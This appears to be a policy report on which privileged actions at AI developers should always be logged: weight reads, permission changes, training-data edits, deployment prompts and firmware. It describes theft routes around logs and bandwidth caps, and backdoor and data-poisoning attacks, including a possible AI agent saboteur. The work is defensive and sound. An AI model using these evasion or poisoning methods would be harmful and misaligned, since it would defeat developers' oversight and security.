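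Thiergart and colleagues focus more on making unrecorded copying difficult. Systems that touch the weights sit in enclaves where only approved, signed code can run, and interactive coding environments are forbidden. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is supposed to stop anyone from sending the weights out even if every other defence fails. Two people must approve operations on the weights. A company with these controls would have fewer copying routes to log, which makes a short required core more defensible there than on an ordinary cluster.

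NIST is also preparing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which adapt existing controls to particular settings. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the series uses the SP 800-53 controls and will cover generative AI, predictive AI and AI agents. NIST's concept paper of August 2025 also proposed an overlay for AI developers, the one most relevant to training clusters. These overlays are probably the most natural place for a required list, because an overlay can fill in the blank in AU-2. One line naming checkpoint reads, changes to training data and edits to live runs would settle much of what the current standards leave to each company. If an overlay doesn't fill it in, companies that adopt the overlay will still choose for themselves which events to log.

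### Why the EU AI Act doesn't settle it

Articles 12 and 19 of the European Union's AI Act deal with logs, but they do not impose a legal duty to record what administrators do. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law classifies systems as "high-risk" largely by their use, and the category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 19 requires providers to keep the system-generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

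Article 12 also lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the organisations that use the system monitor its operation. All three concern a system in use. A recruitment tool's log, for example, might show which applications the tool processed and how it scored them. It would not show that an engineer at the company that trained the underlying model had copied the weights from a storage bucket, because the copying would not change how the tool scored applications.

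The Act also generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, which is when most training happens. And a large general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because it is large. The reference to substantial modification comes closest to covering an administrator, since a deployment engineer who swapped the weights of a high-risk system already in use might trigger a record. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A regulator might well expect logs as part of that, but the article doesn't name any events to log.

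The technical standards now in preparation appear to have the same focus. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), devotes its first part to logging. If the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, manufacturers who follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding law. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an international standard in final draft, covers event logging in AI systems and is designed for use alongside a risk management system, which again ties the choice of events to the owner's assessment of risk. A company could fully comply with both articles, once they apply to it, and still not know who had read its checkpoints.

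### Volume, price and harm

The main objection to a required core with the rest left to choice is that, in practice, the line between them follows volume and price more than harm. Google says it leaves Data Access logs off because of their size. AWS describes data events as often high-volume and charges for them separately. In these explanations, neither company mentions what an attacker could do. By default, both log creating a virtual network but not copying a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The 1985 criteria, by contrast, put opening a file on the same list as administrators' actions.

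Defenders reply that owners can override the defaults, and the tools for this are good. An AWS customer can filter data events by bucket, folder and call name. A company could log only `GetObject` calls on the folders that hold its checkpoints, which would produce far fewer entries and cost far less than logging calls on every file. A serious AI developer with a security team can set this up in a day and may well have done so already. The objection is therefore weak evidence of what any particular company records. Still, "we use the provider's standard audit logging" is a poor answer when someone asks whether checkpoint reads are logged.

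Overrides can also remove logging that is needed. Google Cloud's settings for Data Access logs let an administrator exempt named accounts, and the administrator may be tempted to exempt a service account that reads checkpoints all day because it generates so many entries. Anyone who later misused that account would also be exempt from those logs.

The selection of events to log also needs upkeep. AWS lists S3's general-purpose buckets and directory buckets as separate resource types, so if a team moves its checkpoints from one to the other, reads of those checkpoints go unlogged until someone adds the new type. The required core helps somewhat when someone deliberately changes the selection, because both providers record changes to logging settings by default, as configuration changes. An investigator could then find out who switched off checkpoint logging and when, but would find no such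 record if it had never been switched on.

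## The case against relying on more recording

A complete record of checkpoint reads would not recover a stolen checkpoint. Some security specialists therefore want developers to put their money and attention into limiting who can reach the weights, with logs in a supporting role. A separate objection from privacy and employment law would apply even if logs caught every thief, because records of what staff do can harm the staff, and a large store of such records is itself worth stealing.

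### Theft that nobody can undo

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024) based largely on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI, argues at length for limiting access. It counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. To run a leaked model, someone with the weights needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The developer can't monitor how that person uses the model or withdraw their access.

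A log entry can also arrive too late to stop a theft. Copying a 1-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so a thief may finish before the entry appears, let alone before somebody acts on an alert.

RAND's report still recommends logging. The first of its five security levels, aimed at amateur attackers, includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when. The second adds a record of every sensitive interaction, kept in a store that accepts new entries but no edits. But level two doesn't cover threats from insiders, whom the report calls one of the biggest risks at that level, so a company could have all the logging it requires and still be open to theft by its own staff. To withstand insiders, level three relies mainly on cutting the number of people with access, making the remaining routes to the weights hard to abuse, and keeping two independent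 layers of defence.

### Fewer copies, people and routes

At level three, a company keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving users, and employees can't make another copy. This matters because a cap or an approval rule on one server doesn't protect a copy on another. In May 2025, researchers at some developers still sometimes had weights on their own laptops, according to Thiergart's conference talk *Security* (2025). She informally estimated that most leading developers were then finishing the second level and moving into the third.

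RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them through a channel that limits what comes out. It also recommends giving no outside service access, which is difficult for a developer that rents its machines. For example, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared unreleased weights with its technology partner Microsoft.

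Many researchers can do their work without opening the weight files. Someone fine-tuning a model could send in examples and training signals and get back only the results. The security team still has to check each function it offers researchers, because a program could collect all the weights by repeatedly calling even a function that returns one chosen weight.

These limits would disrupt existing work, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights and so break the rules as they stand. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Thiergart worries that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government insider programmes would reduce the AI industry's productivity too much.

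### Approvals and expiring access

Multi-party authorisation requires a second person to approve an action before it happens. An engineer who wants to copy a checkpoint to a new data centre submits a request naming the file and the destination. The system holds the command until the approvers accept it, then runs what they approved. For a full copy of the weights, RAND recommends several approvers, including a key executive such as the head of information security. Thiergart and colleagues mention a cryptographic version that splits knowledge of a key between people so that nobody can unlock the weights alone.

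The second person who must approve an action may do so without reading the request, or may be helping with the theft. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. An attacker might also control two employees' machines and use one to approve the other's request overnight. To counter this, RAND's level four adds a wait of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that handles the weights, so that other people have time to see and block it.

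With short-lived access, nobody has standing access to the weights. An engineer requests access for a particular task, receives a credential that works for perhaps four hours, and has to ask again afterwards. This removes forgotten permissions and makes a stolen credential less useful. It does little to stop an engineer from copying the weights while the credential is valid.

### Moving one terabyte through a capped connection

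A limit on outbound bandwidth slows theft even by someone with valid access. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. A company can enforce the limit in hardware, for example with limited-capacity cables, so that an administrator can't raise it through software.

The table works this out for a 1-terabyte model. Apart from the uncapped connection, the rates are examples that RAND gives.

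| Outbound rate | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second, uncapped | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 50 researchers, 1 gigabyte a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 per cent of the model's size a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| One researcher, 1 gigabyte a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

RAND advises setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, because a thief may not need the full-size model. A copy that stores each weight in only 4 bits can still perform decently, and in some designs part of the model may be enough to give dangerous capabilities.

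Individual quotas can add up to a large leak. Fifty researchers acting together, or one attacker with fifty accounts, could remove 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 per cent of the model. The same passage of the report suggests a combined limit of less than 1 per cent a year, so the individual quotas are safe only if the total is capped far below their sum.

Tight caps also interfere with ordinary service. Five per cent of a terabyte a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or fewer than 300 words of plain English, shared among everyone using the model at that site, which is too little to run any popular chatbot. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes easing this with compression, since text compresses much better than weights do. In its design, the most capable model would only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues suggest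 processing results inside the protected area and sending out only what other systems need. They concede that their cap may make training across several sites infeasible, because large transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

The experts interviewed in 2024 disagreed about output limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems. An output limit suits a model used only for a company's own research far better than one that serves the public, and it fails if the model is small compared with its normal output.

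### What developers have reported

Developers now use some of these controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025) reports more than 100 security controls under the company's ASL-3 standard, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and a list of programs allowed to run on staff machines. It also reports preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth. In 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that the standard had proved feasible to implement and that work to improve it had continued.

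This is the company's own judgement of the standard as a whole. It does not establish that the bandwidth cap is low enough to stop a slow theft, and in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. OpenAI already used approvals and expiring access on its research clusters, and it added further controls on access to weights after the July 2026 incident.

The developers' security staff seem to take the stricter proposals seriously. Senior security officers from both companies appear in the acknowledgements of the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, although the draft says this does not imply endorsement.

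### The records that access limits need

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a bandwidth cap slows transfers, which gives a company more time to detect a breach. That extra time is of little use unless someone records the outgoing traffic and looks at it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore recommends that developers monitor outbound channels as well as restrict them, and be able to revoke a privileged user's access quickly.

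Approvals also need a record of who asked, exactly what they asked for, who agreed, and what the system then did. Without the last item, someone with approval to copy one checkpoint could copy two, and the approval record would not show it. RAND requires companies to monitor and record even authorised copying of the full weights.

Emergency access needs the most detailed record of all, because the record may be the only check while that access is open. A company might need such access if the system that serves a model fails at night and the second approver doesn't answer. RAND says it is critical that nobody can bypass multi-party approval of security-relevant code, for example with a command that forces a change through. NIST, however, tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response. If a company keeps an emergency route,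 it should log who used it, why, and which commands they ran each time, and someone else should review the entry soon afterwards.

Access limits also do less against sabotage than against theft. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not their integrity. The engineer in the earlier example who edited a data filter in March sent nothing out of the data centre and never touched the weights. A second approver might have caught the two-line edit, but if not, the investigators in October would still need a log entry showing who made it.

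Bandwidth caps are also nearly useless for protecting research know-how, some of which fits in a few lines of code, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. So the argument is strong where a company has to choose between preventing the weights from being copied and recording the copying, but it gives much less reason to leave changes to data, code or permissions unrecorded.

### What European law asks of a staff log

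In the European Union, a log of what an identifiable administrator did is personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it. The GDPR requires an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep that data no longer than necessary.

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, applies these principles to logging in its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021). It advises organisations to balance the security that logs provide against the surveillance they create and the risks of keeping them too long. The advice is not binding. It concerns applications that process personal data, so it fits a store of training data containing people's messages better than a store of checkpoints.

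CNIL supports logging but restricts how much the entries contain, who may see them and how long they last, so privacy advocates can't quite cite the regulator as an opponent. CNIL recommends recording every time someone creates, reads, changes or deletes personal data, and identifying the individual user. AWS and Google Cloud record less by default, because they leave out most reads. CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions*, a summary of its public consultation, calls logging systems indispensable for the security of personal data.

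CNIL usually recommends keeping logs for six months to a year. A company that chose six months would have deleted its record of the March filter edit by October, though it would still have the record if it had chosen a year. Both periods are shorter than the US government's old 30-month rule required. CNIL accepts up to three years in most cases where logs support internal checks, but only if the organisation can show that misuse would endanger the people whose data it processes, and has documented procedures for investigating it. Stolen weights mainly threaten the developer and perhaps the wider public, so a developer might struggle to use this exception for a checkpoint log. It would have a better chance with CNIL's allowance for keeping logs longer to analyse attacks after they happen, which requires a precise written justification.

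Companies also have to use a log only for its original purpose. A manager could break this rule by using the times of an engineer's checkpoint reads to judge how hard she works. CNIL warns that using security logs for anything else may be a misuse of the data, and suggests that people with access agree to a charter of acceptable uses. Companies must also tell staff that the log exists, what it collects and how long it is kept, which they can do in a notice at login.

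In some countries, employment law adds a step before a company can start recording. French employers must inform and consult the works council, the elected body that represents staff, before they introduce a means of monitoring employees. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply it even to systems that are only capable of such monitoring. An AI developer with engineers in Munich may therefore have to negotiate over session recording, which takes time but also forces the company to say what it wants the recordings for.

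### Whistleblowers

Suppose an employee opens an internal safety evaluation and sends it to a regulator because the company has ignored the findings. A complete read log would give the company a list of everyone who had opened the file. If nine people had opened it, searching their other activity might soon narrow the list to one. The company would run the same search to find someone who had sold the file to a competitor, and it could not distinguish the two cases from the log.

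Records can identify a leaker. In 2017 the US National Security Agency searched its records to find out who had leaked a classified report. According to the FBI's affidavit, six people had printed it, and one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had e-mailed with the news outlet from her work computer. Whether or not she should have leaked the report, other employees could see how quickly the records led to her.

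The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and requires those who receive a report to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential. But an employer may be able to identify the whistleblower from its own logs. Employers also have wide access to work communications. The French law firm Derriennic (2024) describes an appeal court's ruling that e-mails on an employer's system are presumed to be professional, so the employer may open them in the employee's absence unless the employee has marked them as personal.

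The danger is greatest when the person under suspicion is senior, because that person may be able to order the search. An employee who expects a search may stay silent even if nobody runs one. That would harm safety, because reports from colleagues are one way to discover that a leader is loosening the rules through subordinates.

### Secrets in the recordings

Session recordings capture sensitive data that ordinary log entries mostly leave out. An administrator working on a fault may type a password, print a configuration file that contains access keys, or open a customer's conversation with the model, and the recording keeps all of it. Anyone who can watch enough sessions can collect credentials for systems they have no permission to use, and an intruder who breaks into the archive can do the same.

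The manual for `sudo`, the standard Unix program for running commands as an administrator, warns that recorded input may include passwords even when the screen doesn't show them. Newer versions of `sudo` can replace a password with asterisks if the text of the prompt matches a pattern, but they would generally miss a key that someone pastes into an ordinary command.

CNIL gives the risk of attack as one reason for its limit on how long logs are kept, and advises organisations not to copy protected data into the log. An entry can refer to a file without reproducing its contents.

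### Recording less about people

Most of these harms come from recording people's general activity, such as their screens, keystrokes and messages. A log entry showing that an account read a certain checkpoint at 14:02 contains no password and reveals little about the person. It would also rarely expose a whistleblower, who usually needs documents rather than model weights. A company can therefore log every permission change and every read of weights, and be more cautious about recording sessions and logging document reads.

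The substitute is imperfect where someone has a shell on an accelerator node, but logging which files a program opens can cover part of the gap without recording the whole session. A company could also remove interactive access from the machines that hold weights, as the SL5 draft proposes, which would leave no such sessions to record.

A company can restrict who views the recordings it still keeps. CNIL wants access to logs allowed only when it is strictly necessary and specifically authorised. The company could require an incident number and two approvers to open a recording, and record every search in a separate log. This protects whistleblowers only if at least one approver is independent of the managers they might report, which is one argument for keeping the records outside the control of administrators and executives.

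Different records can also be kept for different lengths of time. A company might keep records of permission changes and checkpoint reads for a year but delete session recordings after 30 days unless an investigator has asked to preserve one. If slow sabotage were discovered months later, the recording would be gone, but the entry naming the account would remain. Replacing names with codes and storing the key separately makes casual browsing harder, though the entries are still personal data under the GDPR.

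Limiting access does not spare staff from scrutiny either. The insider programme that RAND recommends includes background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights, and training in how to report suspicious colleagues. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. NIST warns that using personnel records in such programmes can raise significant privacy concerns, and says lawyers should be involved.

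Some employees might reasonably prefer a log entry each time they read a checkpoint to an interview about their finances twice a year. But keeping the list of authorised people short at least limits the intrusion to those on it. If only 20 people can copy the weights, the company has no reason to record the screens of the other 2,000 to find out who copied them.

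## Which actions need a record every time

Even a few administrators take thousands of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, so a company still has to decide which ones to record every time. Doing so makes most sense when an action is rare, can do large or irreversible harm, and would not show up in any other system. In this report, "always logged" means that the company's own policy requires a record every time, whether or not any law does.

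### A test with numbers

An inequality combines these conditions. Recording every instance of an action is worthwhile if

*n* · *c* < *p* · Δ*L*

Here *n* is the number of times a year that people and programs take the action, and *c* is the full cost of one entry, including storage, searching, reviewers' time and any harm to staff privacy. *p* is the chance that someone uses the action to do harm in a given year, and Δ*L* is the loss that a record would then prevent. If another system already shows the action, a second record prevents little further loss, so Δ*L* can be small even when the harm would be large.

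The figures in this section's examples are invented. Suppose a company's staff and programs change permissions 50,000 times a year, and logging each change costs $0.001, or $50 a year in total. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a harmful change each year, and a record would prevent $1 million of the resulting loss, the expected saving is $10,000 a year. These estimates could be badly wrong and logging would still be worth its cost. At the same cost and probability, a record would only need to prevent a loss of more than $5,000.

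Suppose the company's training jobs read its datasets 46.7 billion times a year, or about 1,500 times a second. Even at $0.000003 an entry, recording every read costs about $140,000. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful read and the same $1 million at stake, the expected saving is only $1,000.

This second answer depends heavily on the $1 million figure. If the records would spare the company a $500 million loss, say by revealing a poisoned dataset before an expensive training run, the expected saving rises to $500,000 and the company should record every read. Logging them all becomes worthwhile once the avoidable loss reaches about $140 million, which is less than some models may cost to train. So two people who agree about prices and volumes can still disagree about whether to log, because they disagree about whether read records could avert such a loss. Read records usually couldn't,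 because someone poisons a dataset by writing to it, and the training job that later reads the bad file is doing its normal work.

A company can also change the answer by defining the action more narrowly. If people, rather than training jobs, make 2 million of those reads, recording only the reads by people costs $6 a year. An insider could still use a training job's account, so the company should also record reads by that account from any machine outside the training cluster.

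Random sampling helps when the harm takes many reads. Logging one read in 200 costs about $700 a year and gives a 99 per cent chance of recording at least one read by a thief who needs 1,000 to copy a dataset. If a single read does the harm, sampling at that rate divides both the cost and the chance of catching it by 200, so an action that failed the test still fails.

Irreversible harm complicates the test. A stolen model can be an enormous loss, but a record of the theft can help prevent only later harm, such as a second theft through the same account. Logging may be more valuable as a deterrent. RAND advises developers to tell employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, so that anyone tempted to copy the weights knows about the monitoring. The inequality omits this benefit because it holds *p* fixed.

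The savings from different records also overlap. A company that records every read of its weights gains less from recording the permission change that made the read possible, although some duplication is worthwhile because any one log can fail. Nobody has good figures for *p*, so the test is better for separating actions whose costs differ by a factor of a thousand than for settling close cases.

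### Details that every entry needs

An entry for any of these actions needs to show who did what, when and where, plus a few other details. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a paper about controls on AI agents, summarises compliance guidance that also calls for recording which human authorised the action, the data's classification, the result of any policy check and a tamper-evident time stamp. These fields suit human administrators equally well. A ticket or approval number can link the entry to the authorisation record.

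The same guidance recommends creating the entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it after the workflow finishes. An administrator can stop a workflow after it has copied a file but before it has written its summary.

### Permissions and logging settings

Permission changes are the first actions to log every time, because many attacks need one. An outsider with a stolen password may use it to create a second account, and a thief may give himself access to a checkpoint. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on how attackers could secretly alter AI models, singles out executives as a threat because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

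The log entry for a permission change should name the account that made the change, the account and resource it affected, the approver, and the date when the new permission expires. It should also mark any override of the normal approval. It should include both the old and new permissions, because a command that replaces a policy often contains only the new text. Otherwise, an investigator would have to find the previous change to learn what the old policy allowed, and that change could be years old and no longer in the log.

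Changes to logging are rarer still, perhaps a few hundred a year, and they matter most when the suspect is an administrator who runs the logs. They include turning a log off, exempting an account, adding a filter, shortening the time the company keeps entries, and sending entries elsewhere. Each entry should give the setting before and after the change, so that an investigator can work out which actions went unrecorded and for how long.

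The big cloud providers record most such changes by default, but an administrator can also change logging without using the cloud's interfaces. For example, MLflow, a widely used open-source model registry, logs its use properly only if an operator starts its server with several options that Hawkins lists. An administrator who restarts the server without those options reduces its logging, and the cloud's audit log may contain no trace of the change. The company therefore also has to record start-up commands and edits to configuration files.

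RAND's second level requires companies to record "sensitive interactions", which include access to any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. Permission rules and logging settings both fit that description.

### Every read of the weights

RAND's definition also includes direct access to the weights and access to any code that can reach them. The main threat here is theft by an insider or by an outsider with stolen credentials.

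These reads pass the test easily. If people and programs read checkpoint files 20 million times a year, and all the other figures are the same as in the dataset example, recording every read at $0.000003 each costs $60. With a 0.1 per cent chance of harm and $1 million at stake, the expected saving is $1,000.

The log entry for any access to model weights should record the person or program, the exact checkpoint, the amount of data read, the destination and the approval. The amount helps distinguish a program that inspects one layer of a model from one that copies the whole model, since both may make permitted reads. For a decryption, the entry should identify the file as well as the key, since one key may protect hundreds of checkpoints. For an export, it should record whether someone converted the weights to another format.

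Hawkins shows how much detection depends on these entries. He wrote a search for AWS logs that finds any identity and network address that, within 24 hours, listed the available models, looked up the details of one, checked whether the storage bucket keeps old versions, and downloaded files. It found the data scientist's account that his team had compromised and used to steal a model. Without the download entries, the log would show only that someone had looked up models and a storage setting. His search for tampering also looks for an upload. Both searches require logging in the storage behind the registry, and he recommends that companies turn it on. He tested the searches on attacks whose steps he already knew, so the results don't show how often an honest data scientist would trigger them.

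The storage log may also not show who downloaded a model. When someone downloads it through a registry, the registry may fetch the file using its own service account, so the storage log lists the registry as the reader. The company then needs the registry's log to find the person. Hawkins gives a simple search for download requests in MLflow's log.

### Copies outside the logged store

Companies turn on logging for a specific location, such as a storage bucket, but the weights can be copied out of it. RAND warns that attackers can still steal a model from a well-protected system if less secure copies exist elsewhere. It gives the example of a researcher copying the weights to a separate server to work with them. The original store logs the copying once, and anyone can then read the new file repeatedly without leaving an entry in that store's log.

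Reads of a new checkpoint copy can go unlogged even when a company rents everything from one provider. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys controls on AI models in use, notes that customers of Google's Vertex AI, a service for training and running models, have to turn on Data Access logs separately for each project. If a team copies a checkpoint into a new project, reads of that copy aren't recorded until someone turns on the logs.

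RAND's second level applies the same requirements to every copy. The company must either prevent people from making copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. A search can compare file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), but this finds only exact duplicates. A model converted from 16 bits per weight to 4 has a different hash and is about a quarter of the size. The search should also look for large files in any format that can hold weights, including inside backups and disk snapshots.

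Preventing untracked copies is better where a company can do it. The copying tool could block copies to any destination that doesn't already log reads, and the entry for each copy could then point to the destination's read log. Hawkins's advice to delete old model files regularly also helps, because it leaves fewer places to monitor.

Extra copies also make the main store's log less useful. An insider who knows about an unlogged copy will probably take that one, so even a complete record of reads from the main store prevents less loss than one would expect.

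### Changes to what the model learns

A company should record every edit to training code, the training data mix, checkpoints, and the code that scores a model's answers during training (the reward code). An attacker, who might be an employee, an intruder or an AI agent, could use such edits to harm the model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when it sees a certain trigger. It might also have a "secret loyalty" and pursue the attacker's interests without any trigger, though Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities to do this.

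A company should log every edit to training data, because even a small one may be enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents could put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow with model size.

Their report also calculates how a data filter affects the attack. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion tokens, and a backdoor needs the 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, to get past the filter. If the filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens. If it catches 99 per cent, the attacker needs only about 29 million. An insider who slightly loosens the filter can therefore cut the amount of text the attacker has to plant by a factor of ten, without adding any bad data. The calculation assumes that a result from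 fairly small models holds for a model with 5 trillion parameters, which nobody has shown, but the tenfold ratio doesn't depend on that assumption.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs of all changes to data filters, and a record of every modification, filter and transformation that staff apply to the data. They also want a record of which model produced each sample of AI-written text. A model can pass a trait to another model through text that looks harmless, provided both come from the same base model.

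For some of these attacks, the record may be the only lead. Banerjee and Aarne describe a technique called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. If inspecting the data doesn't reveal the poison, investigators have to rely on records of who added or changed the data. A separate record adds less when someone crudely damages the weights, because setting weights to zero or adding random noise causes a sudden jump in the model's error, which developers already measure at each checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone replacing a whole model with a poisoned one, and recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage.

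Logs of privileged actions can't catch an attacker who plants poisoned text on public websites and waits for a developer to collect it, because that attacker needs no access to the company. The useful record for this attack is the address of each source and the time of collection. Most post-training data, by contrast, come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet these data less thoroughly, so a log of edits is most valuable in post-training.

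*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends linking each training run to a specific version of its dataset and recording enough of the run's configuration to reproduce it. If training uses human feedback, the paper also recommends recording the preference data, the reward models built from it, and the runs that used those models. Approvals and waivers go into the same audit trail. For an edit to a live run, the company would also need to record the changed lines, the training step at which the change took effect, and the last checkpoint before it.

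Banerjee and Aarne say that full provenance, a complete history of the model's state, means storing snapshots at each training step, possibly with the weights, gradients, random seeds and batches of data. They say this would likely create major storage bottlenecks. Saving a 1-terabyte model at each of 100,000 steps would produce 100 petabytes of weights alone. Recording the edits and keeping the ordinary checkpoints is a practical compromise, though an investigator could not replay exactly what happened between two checkpoints.

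### Prompts, filters and the model in service

Someone with deployment rights can change how a model behaves without altering its training. Banerjee and Aarne raise the possibility of a malicious system prompt that contains the trigger for a backdoor. The model could pass every test under the normal prompt and start misbehaving for all its users once the new prompt is live.

Deployment logs should record who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model is meant to behave. The intended behaviour is easy to leave out because everyone involved knows it at the time. Two years later, that record may be an investigator's only way to tell a malicious change from a product decision that turned out badly.

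Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need with an imaginary bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which model version was running, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, which customers had the new version, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They say that in many current deployments, these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and e-mail threads.

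An entry for this kind of change should therefore contain the prompt's full text or version number, the safety filter's settings, the model's hash, the share of users affected, the start time, the approver and the tests. These changes are rare compared with users' requests, so the company can keep long entries. Because a log shows only what someone deployed through the normal route, Banerjee and Aarne also suggest checking periodically that the weights in service match the approved model's hash.

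### Emergency access, shells, firmware and network rules

Emergency access should always be logged because it removes the other checks. Shell logins on training nodes should be too, because the cloud's audit log doesn't cover what happens inside the nodes. An outsider with stolen credentials or an insider who wants to avoid the normal tools could use either. Hawkins advises companies to limit remote-access services such as SSH, the usual way to open a shell on a remote machine, and to monitor them heavily for unusual activity.

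A login entry should include the account, the machine, the network address, the start and end times, the reason, and whether the person gained root. If 500 engineers each open ten shells on each of 250 working days, recording all 1.25 million logins at $0.001 an entry costs $1,250 a year. The expected saving is $10,000 if the risk is the same as for permission changes, so even a fairly common action can be worth logging every time. The entry doesn't show what the person did in the shell, so for emergency access the company needs to record the commands too.

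Firmware changes and hardware management should also be logged every time, although the support for this is weaker because the main published recommendations barely cover it. They belong on the list because they happen below the operating system, where software on the machine can't reliably report them. The concern is misuse by the cloud provider's staff, technicians and anyone who has broken into the management network. An entry should identify the machine by its serial number, give the firmware's version and hash before and after, and name the technician and the work order. A fleet of 10,000 servers, each updated four times a year, would produce only 40,000 entries a year.

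RAND's third level comes close to this by comparing the software that protects the weights with a protected reference copy. A mismatch would show that something changed but not who changed it. In a rented facility, the provider usually holds the records that would show who did, so the customer has to get access to them by contract.

Changes to outbound network rules, such as opening a route to a new destination or raising a bandwidth cap, need a record mainly because they could help someone steal a model. The entry should contain the old and new rules, the destination, the permitted rate, the approver and the rule's expiry time. The company has to record each change as it happens, because a daily snapshot of the settings could miss a rule that was in force for only 15 minutes, which can be long enough to copy a whole model.

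### Actions to record selectively

Routine dataset reads fail the test at ordinary values, and a smaller record can serve most of the same purposes. If each training run has one entry that names the exact dataset version, an investigator can find every model that learned from a poisoned file without a list of individual reads. Daily totals for each account would also help reveal someone who copied a whole dataset. Reads of personal data are an exception, because France's data protection regulator recommends recording all of them. A company might also record every read of its small, private post-training datasets, since the volume is low.

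Read-only status queries, such as listing jobs or checking whether a machine is healthy, come mostly from monitoring tools that repeat them every few seconds. They change nothing and expose little. But an intruder who doesn't know the system has to look around, and three of the four steps in Hawkins's search for model theft are read-only queries, so his search wouldn't work on a log that recorded only changes. It probably makes sense for a company to decide by system, recording every such query to the model registry, the key store and the directory of accounts, and dropping the health checks.

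A full session recording can show details that a login entry doesn't, such as whether an engineer opened a checkpoint or only restarted a job. It also captures passwords and other private material, so its drawbacks go well beyond the price of storage. A company could record every session on machines that hold its newest weights, and record sessions on other machines only when there is a particular reason.

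Packet capture stores the contents of network traffic. A fully used 10-gigabit connection carries 108 terabytes a day, and encryption makes most of it unreadable. Summaries that record the two addresses, the times and the number of bytes are far smaller. They contain most of what an investigator needs to spot weights being copied out of the cluster, since a careful thief would encrypt the weights. The company can keep summaries of all traffic leaving the cluster and capture packets only during an investigation.

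### What should switch fuller logging on

Fuller logging should start automatically when an event suggests that the basic entries won't be enough. Opening emergency access should trigger it, as should changing the logging settings or an outbound rule. Other triggers could be an account's first download of a checkpoint, or the sequence of catalogue queries and downloads that Hawkins searches for.

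RAND lists further warning signs, though it proposes them for anomaly detection, not as triggers for logging. They include jumps in traffic volume, unusually long connections, a large rise in the number of connections, and large amounts of output that isn't readable text. In its advice on suspicious queries to a model, RAND also recommends adding up a user's behaviour across sessions, because many small sessions can hide an unusual total. The same applies to downloads, since a thief who takes one file a day will stay below any daily limit.

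The person who triggers the extra recording must not be able to cancel it, or administrators could avoid it just when it matters. The recording should also end after a fixed period unless someone renews it, because otherwise each false alarm would permanently increase the surveillance of staff.

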